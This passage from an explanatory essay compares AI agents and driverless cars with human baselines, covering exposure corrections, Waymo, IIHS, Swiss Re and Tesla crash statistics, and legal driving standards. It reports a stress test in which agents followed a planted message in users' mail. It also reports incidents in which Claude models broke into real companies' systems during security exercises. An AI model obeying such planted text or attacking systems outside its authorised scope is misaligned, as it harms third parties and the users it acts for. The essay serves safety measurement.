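Here F is the failure rate over all runs, e is the share of runs in which the agent read the hazard, c is the failure rate after reading it, and u is the failure rate without reading it. For the acquaintance's message, F is 0.742 × 47.6% + 0.258 × 7.1%, or about 37%. The 7.1% covers runs in which the agent broke the user's instruction without reading the message, for example by paying the wrong person. Some of the failures after reading the message would therefore probably have happened anyway.

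The correction can change the order of the models. Qwen3.5 122B, a comparatively weak model, followed the acquaintance's message in 26% of all runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 36%. But Qwen had read the message in only 54% of its runs, and Claude in 96%. In the runs where the model read it, Qwen followed it in 41% and Claude in 37%. Qwen's apparent advantage disappears, though the remaining gap is too small to rank the two with much confidence. More generally, Lia and Dipta found that stronger models read more of the hazards, so a failure rate over all runs tends to make the weaker ones look better than they are.

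The failure rate over all runs still matters to users, who aren't harmed by a message that their agent ignores. The rate among runs in which the agent read the message is better for judging how it responds, but those runs may not resemble the others. Agents decide what to read, and a weak model may reach the message mainly in easier tasks. Like the driver who avoids difficult turns, an agent also gets no credit under this measure for staying out of mail it doesn't need.

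Neither rate can be applied to a real office, because the study was a stress test. The researchers planted the hazards, and in 195 of the 206 scenarios behind the tasks they also added a sentence asking the agent to read the user's messages. A human baseline would require observing staff in the same situations and recording which messages they opened.

### Weighting a benchmark by real use

Even a failure rate per opportunity is only part of the risk, because some opportunities arise far more often than others. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 relied mainly or solely on pass–fail proportions. They propose multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how common that kind is in real use:

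calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

This is the formula r = q × c from the stress-test example, with the prevalence as q and the failure rate as c. The researchers took refusal rates from AIR 2024, a safety benchmark, and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. These are the results for Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024 that serves here only to illustrate the method:

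| Kind of request | Failure rate on the benchmark | Share of real queries | Estimated failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The failure rates differ by a factor of about 9, and the estimated frequencies by a factor of about 1,000. Most of the difference in frequency comes from what people ask rather than how the model responds.

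The calculation assumes that WildChat's users are typical and that the model fails as often on real requests as on the benchmark's, which may be deliberately difficult. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the sampling bias in such data and claim only that even rough estimates of prevalence can change how we interpret a benchmark. Frequency also doesn't measure severity, and one harmful answer about self-harm may do more damage than a thousand answers with sexual content.

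The prevalence, q, doesn't always matter when comparing an agent with humans. If an agent and a clerk receive the same stream of one kind of request, q is the same for both and cancels out, so the ratio of their risks is the agent's c divided by the clerk's. With several kinds of request, the overall rate is the sum of q × c over all kinds, and the comparison is fair only if it uses the same mix of requests for both, an adjustment known as standardisation.

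### When nobody knows the exposure

Sometimes the denominator is missing. Few operators of driverless cars publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crashes per mile for most fleets as researchers have for Waymo's. Quasi-induced exposure instead estimates exposure from the parties who did not cause a crash. In a rear-end crash, the car in front is roughly a random sample of the traffic. If a tenth of the cars hit from behind are blue, then blue cars should make up about a tenth of the traffic.

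Suppose a group of cars drives E miles. Per mile, its cars run into the vehicle ahead at a rate s, and other vehicles run into them from behind at a rate k. The group then has S = s × E crashes as the striking party and K = k × E as the struck party. Dividing one by the other removes the mileage:

S / K = s / k

To compare driverless cars (D) with human drivers (H), researchers divide the two ratios:

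(S_D / K_D) / (S_H / K_H) = (s_D / s_H) × (k_H / k_D)

The key assumption is that k_D equals k_H, meaning that other vehicles run into both groups equally often per mile. The result is then s_D / s_H, the driverless cars' striking rate relative to human drivers'.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) applied the method to the crash reports that operators of automated driving systems must file with NHTSA, using NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes for comparison. In rear-end crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag, driverless cars were the striking party about once for every eight times they were struck, a ratio of 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). The human ratio was 1.000, almost by construction, because a rear-end crash between two human drivers adds one striking and one struck car to the same group. Other definitions of a reportable crash gave driverless ratios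 between 0.077 and 0.150. Excluding the dominant operator gave 0.143, but with a wider interval of 0.00 to 0.45.

If driverless cars brake abruptly, other vehicles may run into them more often per mile, and the ratio will exaggerate their advantage. By the formula, if k_D is twice k_H, the true relative striking rate is 0.24 instead of 0.12. The difference would disappear only if other vehicles hit driverless cars about eight times as often per mile as they hit human-driven ones, which seems unlikely.

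Jang looked for signs of this bias by comparing how often driverless and human-driven cars were stationary when they crashed. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, driverless cars were stationary in 65% of cases and human-driven cars in 6%. In rear-end crashes the shares were 52% and 65%, so driverless cars were not stationary unusually often in that type of crash. However, a car that brakes hard may still be moving when it is hit from behind, so the check doesn't rule out abrupt braking.

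The ratio covers only rear-end crashes, and the rest of Jang's study compares the mix of crash types, not how often crashes happen. Turns across another vehicle's path made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, the figure was 0.19 to 0.56 times. Those shares alone don't show that driverless cars have fewer such crashes per mile, because if other drivers hit them from behind very often, the share of every other crash type would shrink.

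Jang also found two problems with the events themselves. Researchers often treat a tow as a sign of a serious crash, but operators of driverless cars tow any car that can't resume driving itself, even if it has little damage. Tow trucks took only the driverless vehicle in 791 of the reported crashes and the other party's vehicle in 159. When Jang counted every tow, the share of reversing crashes in the severe group appeared to be 10.3 times the human share, and the share of same-direction sideswipes 2.2 times. When Jang counted only tows of the other party's vehicle, no reversing crashes remained in the severe group and the figure for sideswipes fell to 0.34. An office could make the same mistake if its software opened an incident ticket for every file an agent restored, but not for files that clerks restored.

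The second problem was that 52% of the crashed driverless vehicles had nobody inside. At least one person was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes in Jang's comparison and 66% of the human ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. With only occupied driverless cars, the injury share is 44% and the gap shrinks to 21.8 points, so empty cars account for about 42% of the original gap. Empty cars are a real benefit in terms of how many people get hurt, because a human-driven taxi on its way to the next customer still has a driver in it. But this benefit doesn't show how well the system protects people who are in the car. Counting only occupied cars is an imperfect adjustment, since trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed.

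Quasi-induced exposure might work in an office where agents and staff edit the same documents and nobody has counted the edits. Researchers could count how often an agent overwrites someone else's work and how often someone overwrites the agent's. They would have to assume that people and agents lose work in proportion to how much they edit. An agent that saves every few seconds could break that assumption, just as a car that brakes abruptly does in crash studies.

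### Incidents without a denominator

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, involving six runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). That is 4.3 runs per 100,000 reviewed.

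In September, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security, and found no further case as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1.5 per 100 million. The rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000 because the scan added transcripts that mostly offered no opportunity for a break-in.

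Even the higher rate does not show how often Claude attacks a real system when it can. The incidents happened because a misconfiguration had left internet access open, and Anthropic doesn't report how many runs had that access. The rate per opportunity would be 7% if there were 100 such runs, or 0.007% if there were 100,000. The rate also depends on what counts as an event. Four of the seven runs attacked the same company in the same exercise, and Anthropic counts them as one incident.

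Runs are also an uneven unit because they vary in length and the risk can change within them. Those in the incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. When Anthropic replayed parts of the most serious incident and inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped immediately in 90% of cases if the reminder came last, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns after the reminder. A thousand short runs may therefore together carry less risk than one long run with the same total number of actions.

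The rate does not describe ordinary use either, because the prompts told Claude to break into a system and the models ran without the public versions' safeguards. In simulated versions of the scenario, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, but Anthropic does not know how often similar conditions arise in deployment. A human baseline would require counting how many security professionals attacked a real company when given the same exercises and the same open connection.

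## How was the human baseline for driverless cars built, and what does it show?

Unlike those security tests, driverless taxis have a human record to compare them with. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes how far its cars drive and compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. By the same comparison, they had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 82% fewer with any reported injury.

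Each percentage is calculated from the number of crashes and miles driven for both Waymo and people. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that the validity of the comparison depends on how researchers build the human baseline and how closely it matches the places and conditions in which the cars drive.

### Which crashes count

The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that operators must file with NHTSA. Until June 2025, operators had to report even trivial damage, and one report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers rarely report such minor damage. NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage, and 32% of crashes with an injury, are not reported to the police.

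*Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers, who had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. The Waymo cars had 372 crash reports in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million, which is 83% above the human rate. But these reports included incidents that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported to the police, so the two rates aren't comparable. Leaving those incidents out reduced the count to 64, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate.

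Waymo avoids most of this judgement by using outcomes that both sets of records state outright.

| Outcome | When a Waymo crash counts | When a human crash counts |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | The federal report alleges an injury to anyone | The police report records an injury to anyone; a correction adds unreported crashes |
| Airbag deployed | The federal report or Waymo's own data show a deployment in any vehicle | The police report records a deployment in any vehicle |
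| Serious injury or worse | The federal report alleges a serious or fatal injury, and the police report confirms it | The police report records a serious or fatal injury |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car and those in which its car was hit in a valid parking space, because police databases don't list such vehicles as crashed either.

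The human and Waymo rates both count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A Waymo that collides with someone after 100 miles has the same record as each of them, but its rate would look twice as high if the human rate were given as one crash per 200 miles. This mistake is easy to make because official summaries often list crashes. In 2022, 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the US involved 10.5 million vehicles, which gives a human rate of 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

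### Which miles count

The human crashes come from state police records, and the human mileage comes from official traffic estimates for the same areas. Waymo's researchers count only passenger vehicles, since the company runs no lorries or buses, and leave out freeways, where it has driven few miles so far. Freeways have no junctions and hardly any pedestrians, so including them would probably lower the baseline crash rate. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues have since prepared freeway baselines for future comparisons.

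The human mileage is the least certain of the four numbers. Waymo gets its mileage from its cars, but officials estimate everyone else's by sampling traffic on stretches of road and multiplying by the length of each stretch. California estimates the mileage on its smallest roads with a model based on fuel consumption.

A county also contains both dangerous and quiet streets, and taxis don't spread themselves evenly over them. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, therefore divided the map into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated the human crash rate in each. They then averaged the rates, giving each cell the weight it has in Waymo's driving:

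baseline = Σ w_s × r_s

Here w_s is the share of Waymo's miles in cell s, and r_s is the number of human-driven vehicles that crash there per million human miles. This standardisation, with map cells as the conditions, gives the crash rate human drivers would have if they drove where Waymo drives.

The adjustment raised the human rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles in San Francisco and from 4.31 to 4.91 in Phoenix. For injury crashes, the increase was 38% in San Francisco, 19% in Phoenix and 34% in Los Angeles. If those increases still hold, undoing the adjustment in the three cities would lower Waymo's overall any-injury reduction from 82% to about 77%. The adjustment doesn't always favour Waymo. The company drove most of its first 100,000 miles in San Francisco in the Sunset, a district with relatively few crashes, so reweighting lowered the human baseline.

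A cell of that size can still contain both a busy avenue and a cul-de-sac. The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo's published figures don't adjust for the time of day. Chen and colleagues estimated the effect of time of day only for San Francisco, using human mileage from 2016.

| Time of day | Waymo's miles | Human miles | Human airbag crash rate (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 am to 6 am | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.87 |
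| 6 am to 9 am | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.52 |
| 9 am to 3:30 pm | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.87 |
| 3:30 pm to 6:30 pm | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.85 |
| 6:30 pm to 3 am | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.52 |

Multiplying each rate by Waymo's share of miles and adding the results gives 1.15, so people who drove at Waymo's hours would have about 15% more airbag crashes (Chen and colleagues get 16% from unrounded data). They report an increase of 5% for all injury crashes and 12% for serious injuries, although the rates they print imply 19% for serious injuries, so either the 12% or the printed rates are probably wrong. Leaving out the time of day seems to make Waymo's cars look slightly worse than they should in its comparison. The adjustments for time and place can't simply be multiplied together, because the districts with the most nightlife are busy late at night and the two adjustments may overlap. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues,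 in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, have since used a new source of mileage data to build baselines by hour and weekday.

### Rebuilding the serious-injury result

The human baseline is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so human drivers would have had about 57 such crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's less rounded figures, a 94.8% reduction and 55 fewer crashes, imply 58 expected crashes and 3 observed. Based on the city rates, two of the three were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix.

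With so few crashes, luck matters. If serious crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The exact 95% interval starts at the mean L for which 3 or more crashes would have a probability of only 2.5%, and ends at the mean U for which 3 or fewer would:

1 − e^(−L) × (1 + L + L²/2) = 0.025, so L = 0.62

e^(−U) × (1 + U + U²/2 + U³/6) = 0.025, so U = 8.77

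Dividing by the 58 expected crashes gives a reduction of between 85% and 99%. This treats the human rate as exact, which introduces little error because that rate is based on far more crashes.

Late police reports could change the result about as much as chance could. Waymo needs a police report to class an injury as serious, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. If late reports added two serious crashes, the count would rise from 3 to 5 and the reduction would fall to 91%.

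The other results are based on larger counts, with about 80 airbag crashes against the 437 predicted by the baseline, and 183 injury crashes against 1,024. They have also been stable. In June, Waymo (2026) published the previous release, which covered more than 220 million miles and gave reductions of 94%, 82% and 82%.

### The correction for unreported injuries

Only the any-injury baseline includes a correction for underreporting. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, the police records contain the other 68%, and the true rate is

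true rate = reported rate / (1 − 0.32)

Waymo's cars had a rate of 0.67 per million miles, 82% below the corrected human baseline of 3.77. Without the correction for underreporting, the baseline would be 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and the reduction would be 74%. Without the map-cell adjustment as well, the reduction would be about 67%.

Waymo calls the correction a "32% underreporting adjustment" but doesn't write out the formula. The 32% is the share of all injury crashes that go unreported, so the reported rate should be divided by 0.68, not multiplied by 1.32. If Waymo had multiplied by 1.32, the reported rate behind the corrected rate of 3.77 would be 2.86, and the uncorrected reduction would be 77%. The choice between these formulas matters less here than the choice of whether to correct at all.

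The 32% is a national estimate based on police and insurance data and a telephone survey. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities. Teoh and colleagues add that the method assumes unreported crashes resemble the minor ones that Waymo must report. Neither problem could reverse the result, since a reduction of 74% remains even if every injury is reported to the police. The airbag and serious-injury baselines are not corrected, because nobody has a good estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported. These baselines are probably somewhat low, which makes Waymo's reductions look smaller than they are.

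### Baselines from IIHS and Swiss Re

Teoh and colleagues corrected for underreporting by removing from the Waymo figure any crashes that people wouldn't have reported, rather than by adding unreported crashes to the human figure. They merged 1,692 federal records from 2021 to 2024 into 977 incidents and dropped about a quarter, for example because the car was on private property or a human was driving. For the remaining 736, which involved several companies, they read the operator's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, disregarding the cost of the sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, including the 64 driverless Waymo crashes.

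Of those 64, only 25 were a clear "yes". Counting them alone would make the reduction 88% instead of 68%, so the researchers chose the version less favourable to Waymo. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases. The pattern suggests that their judgements were sensible. But by those shares the police were involved in about 180 of the 736 incidents, somewhat more than the 159 they counted, so their count may be a little low. (Police may also turn out for a driverless car when they wouldn't for an ordinary one.)

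The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a baseline that uses insurance claims, so it needs no police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, other people made nine claims against Waymo for property damage and two for bodily injury. These are 88% and 92% fewer, respectively, than for human-driven vehicles in the same regions, which implies about 75 and 25 expected claims. The exact Poisson interval for two observed injury claims is 0.24 to 7.2, so the reduction in injury claims could be from about 71% to 99%.

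| Analysis | Miles | Event | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or worse | 95% |
| | | Airbag deployed | 82% |
| | | Any reported injury | 82% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Police-reportable crash | 68% |
| | | Injury crash | 81% |
| Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Property-damage claim | 88% |
| | | Bodily-injury claim | 92% |

Severity explains part of the spread. Minor crashes often involve another driver running into a stationary or slow Waymo, which the Waymo's driving can only partly prevent. For injury crashes, Teoh and colleagues estimate an 81% reduction, within a percentage point of Waymo's own figure. But their estimate is based on 14 crashes and leaves out 7 of unknown severity. Counting all 7 as injury crashes would lower the reduction to about 72%.

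Insurance claims depend on liability. A driver who runs into the back of a waiting taxi normally has no claim against its owner, so most such crashes don't appear in the Swiss Re count, but the other two analyses include them. This probably explains why the reduction in property-damage claims is so much larger than the reduction in police-reportable crashes.

The choice of area matters most in San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was only 35% below the human baseline, compared with 76% in Phoenix. The human baseline looks like a bigger reason for this gap than inconsistent police reporting, which Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested might be responsible. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and got 2.40 crashes per million miles, while Chen and colleagues got 5.86 for San Francisco County, where Waymo drove. Waymo's rate of 1.56 is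 73% lower than 5.86, which is similar to the result in Phoenix, where the two human baselines are close (4.63 and 4.31).

Waymo's overall result depends heavily on San Francisco, which accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that the human baseline predicts. If the human rate there were half of what Waymo assumes, the overall reduction in any-injury crashes would be about 75%.

Pooling the cities, by contrast, hardly affects the IIHS result. Most of the human miles were in Phoenix and Los Angeles, while Waymo drove mainly in Phoenix and San Francisco. Reweighting the human rates to Waymo's mix of cities changes the reduction from 68% to 67%.

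### Disputes over the results

Waymo's employees did most of this research, and the company has an interest in its cars scoring well. But the crash reports are public, and Waymo publishes its miles and the human crash counts for each map cell, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. Journals have also reviewed papers that use the method, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The IIHS study is the best evidence against company bias, because IIHS selected the crashes and built the human baseline itself.

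Even IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and on operators for the crash descriptions. When Jang had a language model read such descriptions, it identified the driverless car as the one that struck the other party in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded point of contact showed this. The IIHS researchers may well have read more carefully, and the federal forms gave them separate entries for injuries and airbags. Still, the operators' wording may have influenced their finding that Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle only twice in two-vehicle crashes.

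The overall reductions also hide large differences between types of crash. These are Waymo's figures for crashes with any reported injury:

| Crash type | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
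| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from the human baseline but nearly half of Waymo's. Among airbag crashes, Waymo had 9 head-on collisions where 13 were expected and 19 secondary collisions where 30 were expected, but neither difference is statistically significant. In rear-end crashes between two vehicles, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars struck another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They were struck 40% less often, though the uncertainty interval for that figure just includes no difference.

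The safety engineer Phil Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, argues that the companies should ask whether the car could have avoided the crash, rather than who was to blame. Waymo's headline figures ignore fault, which partly answers his objection, but they can't show how many of the 88 front-to-rear crashes gentler braking might have prevented.

Driverless cars sometimes travel with no one inside, which lowers the injury count. But a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not it is empty, and crashes in which an airbag deploys are down by the same 82%.

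Koopman also considers the average driver an unfair comparison for a new car full of safety equipment, because the average includes drunk drivers and twenty-year-old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its service on current traffic, which includes those drivers and cars. The claims study partly addresses the point about equipment. Compared with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo's cars still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. A sober, attentive driver would be a stricter standard, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

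There is little evidence on deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million Waymo miles, but only 1.1 would be expected at the human rate, and a count of zero would then occur by chance about one time in three. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths and says it has too few miles for one. It had three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, so at most three were fatal, apart from any "unknown" cases. At the IIHS human rate, about six fatal crashes would be expected over that distance. If all three serious crashes were fatal, the count would not be clearly below six.

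All these figures describe past driving. Koopman warns that any software update could introduce a serious fault, and Jang's insurance paper treats each release as a change in the insured risk. Waymo pools all its releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group. The steady results suggest that no update so far has done great damage, but they are weak evidence that the next one will be safe. A fault could cause many crashes before it noticeably changed an average over 271.3 million miles.

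Cheap robotaxis might also increase traffic, which a crash rate per mile doesn't measure. Whether that would lead to more crashes depends on which trips the taxis replace. If a car with 82% fewer crashes per mile replaces a human driver, it can drive about 5.6 times as far as the driver did before it causes more crashes. If its passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a train, every mile it drives adds some risk of a crash. Waymo says total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased, but that doesn't follow from its results.

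Koopman's broadest objection is that a falling total can hide a danger to one group. He gives a deliberately extreme example of a country where driverless cars cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but everyone killed is a child on a school crossing. Waymo's figures for pedestrians and cyclists show no such shift, though they don't separate children from adults. Koopman also lists failures that may never enter a crash database, such as blocking a fire engine or driving past a stopped school bus.

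## Which humans should an agent be compared with?

Waymo compared its cars with the average driver, a baseline that includes drunk drivers and old cars, and Koopman objected. They disagree about which people should set the standard. A separate problem is that evaluators may not know which people the data describe. For example, a company might decide to hold its filing agent to the standard of a careful clerk, but its server log might include work by both careful and exhausted clerks without distinguishing between them.

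### Four possible standards

Suppose trained and rested clerks do 90% of the company's filing and delete the wrong files in 5 of 10,000 tasks. Tired or untrained clerks do the other 10% and make that mistake in 30 of 10,000. The average is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 7.5 per 10,000. If the agent's rate is 6, it makes the mistake less often than the average but more often than trained and rested clerks, so whether its rate is good enough depends on which of the two it is compared with. All these figures are invented.

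| Reference person | Wrong deletions per 10,000 tasks | Is the agent's 6 better? |
|---|---|---|
| Average clerk, including the tired and untrained | 7.5 | Yes |
| Trained and rested clerk | 5 | No |
| Archivist with long experience | 2 | No |
| Average clerk whose software queries unusual deletions | 4 | No |

If the agent will replace the whole filing staff, the average clerk is the right comparison for estimating the change in harm, because the tired clerks' mistakes will end too. But the average can be a low standard, and the minimum required to hire a person is lower still. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average licensed 18-year-old. Such people may legally drive, but the roads could become more dangerous, because most drivers today are older and safer, and the young ones improve within a few years.

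The argument for comparing an agent with a careful clerk is that nobody would excuse the agent's mistake because a drunk colleague made the same one. But it is hard to decide which clerks count as careful. If the company excludes every clerk who made a serious mistake, the remaining clerks will by definition have no serious mistakes on record. It has to define carefulness by something it can observe beforehand, such as training or hours of sleep.

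An expert standard makes sense when a mistake would be disastrous or when only experts do the work now. For ordinary filing, that standard could do harm. If the company rejects the agent because an archivist would do better, but no archivist is available, the clerks will keep making 1.5 more wrong deletions per 10,000 tasks than the agent would have.

Where staff already use AI tools, the most realistic alternative to an agent is a clerk who uses them. But this standard changes with every software update, so an agent could fall below it without getting any worse. Records often don't show who had AI help, which is a serious problem for code that people supposedly wrote themselves.

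### The careful driver in law

British law compares automated vehicles with both careful drivers and current traffic. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to draw up principles that aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles.

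UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, prohibits the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and its guidance uses a model of an attentive driver to judge which collisions are preventable. The draft of the newer UN Regulation 185, which covers driverless systems, required safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a guide by the law firm Bennett Jones, describes the final standard in much the same terms.

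The UK Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the British principles, describes how the standard came about. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had considered three options: a careful and competent driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. When the government later proposed the careful and competent driver, 56% of respondents supported the proposal and 39% opposed it.

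Some critics thought the standard was unambitious for machines that don't get tired or drunk, and one survey suggested that a higher standard could considerably increase public support. The department replied that nobody has defined a higher standard and that demanding one would delay the safety benefits. The argument about delay holds only if the vehicles a stricter rule would keep off the road are safer than the drivers they would replace.

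The phrase "careful and competent" is still vague. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority takes it to mean a driver skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, which seems closer to an expert than to an ordinary careful driver.

The department wants to test for behaviours, such as anticipating hazards, rather than set a maximum crash rate. It argues that early fleets will be too small for statistically significant results and that some police forces' crash records are unreliable. But the draft principles allow comparisons with human data if the data come from similar places and sufficiently represent unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding British drivers.

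Crash rates for sober drivers are hard to get from crash records, since nobody knows how many miles sober people drive. If researchers leave out drunk drivers' crashes but still count their miles, sober drivers will look safer than they are.

### How selection bias enters the data

Relying on volunteers can skew a human baseline. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) shows that people aged 16 to 24 made up 37% of the sample in the SHRP 2 driving study but only 12% of licensed US drivers. They had 1,413 severe or police-reportable crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 501 for drivers aged 40 to 54. The overall rate would be about 933 with the volunteers' own age mix, but it is 669 when weighted to match the ages of licensed drivers. A driverless car with 800 such crashes per 100 million miles would therefore appear safer than human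 drivers on the unweighted baseline but less safe on the weighted one.

A log of current long-serving staff also makes people in general look more reliable than they are, because a clerk who keeps deleting the wrong files may lose the job or get other duties. Agents can be selected in the same way. If a company tries five agents, drops the three that did worst in the first month and publishes the record of the other two, some of those two agents' apparent quality will be luck.

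Records also leave out events, as police reports do with minor crashes. In office data this affects people far more than agents.

The allocation of tasks can bias a comparison even when the records are complete. Suppose an office gives its agent mostly easy tasks:

| | Humans | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on easy tasks | 2% | 3% |
| Failure rate on hard tasks | 10% | 12% |
| Share of their tasks that are easy | 20% | 90% |
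| Overall failure rate | 8.4% | 3.9% |

The overall rates are weighted averages:

humans: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%

agent: 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 12% = 3.9%

The agent's overall rate is less than half the humans', although it is worse at both kinds of task. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Standardisation removes it by giving both sides the same mix. With the agent's mix, the human rate is

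0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%

People would therefore have failed on 2.8% of the tasks the agent received, while the agent failed on 3.9%. With the humans' mix of tasks, the agent would fail on 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 12% = 10.2%, while the humans failed on 8.4%. The first comparison shows whether it was a mistake to give the agent its current tasks, and the second predicts what would happen if it took over the humans' tasks too.

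### Tesla's crash comparisons

Tesla sells systems that steer, accelerate and brake while the driver supervises. Drivers choose when to switch them on, much as an office chooses which tasks to give an agent. From 2018, Tesla published the average distance between crashes for cars with its Autopilot system on, and for cars that people drove themselves with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. By these figures, the crash rate with Autopilot was 43% lower on average.

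Most of that gap came from the type of road. Goodall used an earlier study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, in which 93% of the Autopilot distance was on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph. For manual driving the share was 30%. He treated these roads as freeways, and took from SHRP 2 that drivers crash 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads. If x is the crash rate on freeways and p is the share of miles driven there, the overall rate is

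x × (p + 2.01 × (1 − p))

Goodall standardised both groups to the SHRP 2 mix, in which p is 0.28. That multiplies Autopilot's rate by

(0.28 + 0.72 × 2.01) / (0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01) = 1.61

For the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot's rate rises from 23.9 to 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles, while the manual rate hardly changes (48.8 to 49.5). Over all 11 quarters, the average gap between the two rates shrinks from 43% to 10%, and Autopilot has a higher crash rate than manual driving in two of those quarters.

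Tesla owners were also older than other drivers. Fewer than 1% of them were under 25, the age group that crashes most. Applying the SHRP 2 crash rates by age gives 617 crashes per 100 million miles for the owners' age mix and 685 for the age mix of all licensed drivers. Goodall therefore estimates that adjusting for age raises Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. The adjustment affects how Teslas compare with the general public, but not how Autopilot compares with manual driving, because he assumes the same age mix for both.

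The remaining 10% depends heavily on the factor of 2.01, and Autopilot's advantage disappears if the factor is about 2.3. Tesla's 2025 data for manual driving imply a factor of about 3.5 for major collisions, though they use different road categories and cover newer cars. In SHRP 2, airbag crashes were about as common per mile on freeways as elsewhere, which would leave the original gap intact, but there were only about ten of them. These figures don't establish that Autopilot was safer than manual driving on the same roads.

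In January 2023, Tesla changed the human comparison group by merging its separate figures for manual driving with and without active safety features, for all past quarters. Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, compared the old and new figures. For the first quarter of 2021, the old rates were 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles with the features and 102.2 without. The merged rate was 101.6. Since most drivers leave such features on, it should have been much closer to 48.8, and Goodall couldn't establish why it wasn't. With the new figures, Autopilot's advantage in that quarter grew from 51% to 79%, almost entirely because the human rate used for comparison had doubled.

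### Tesla's current figures

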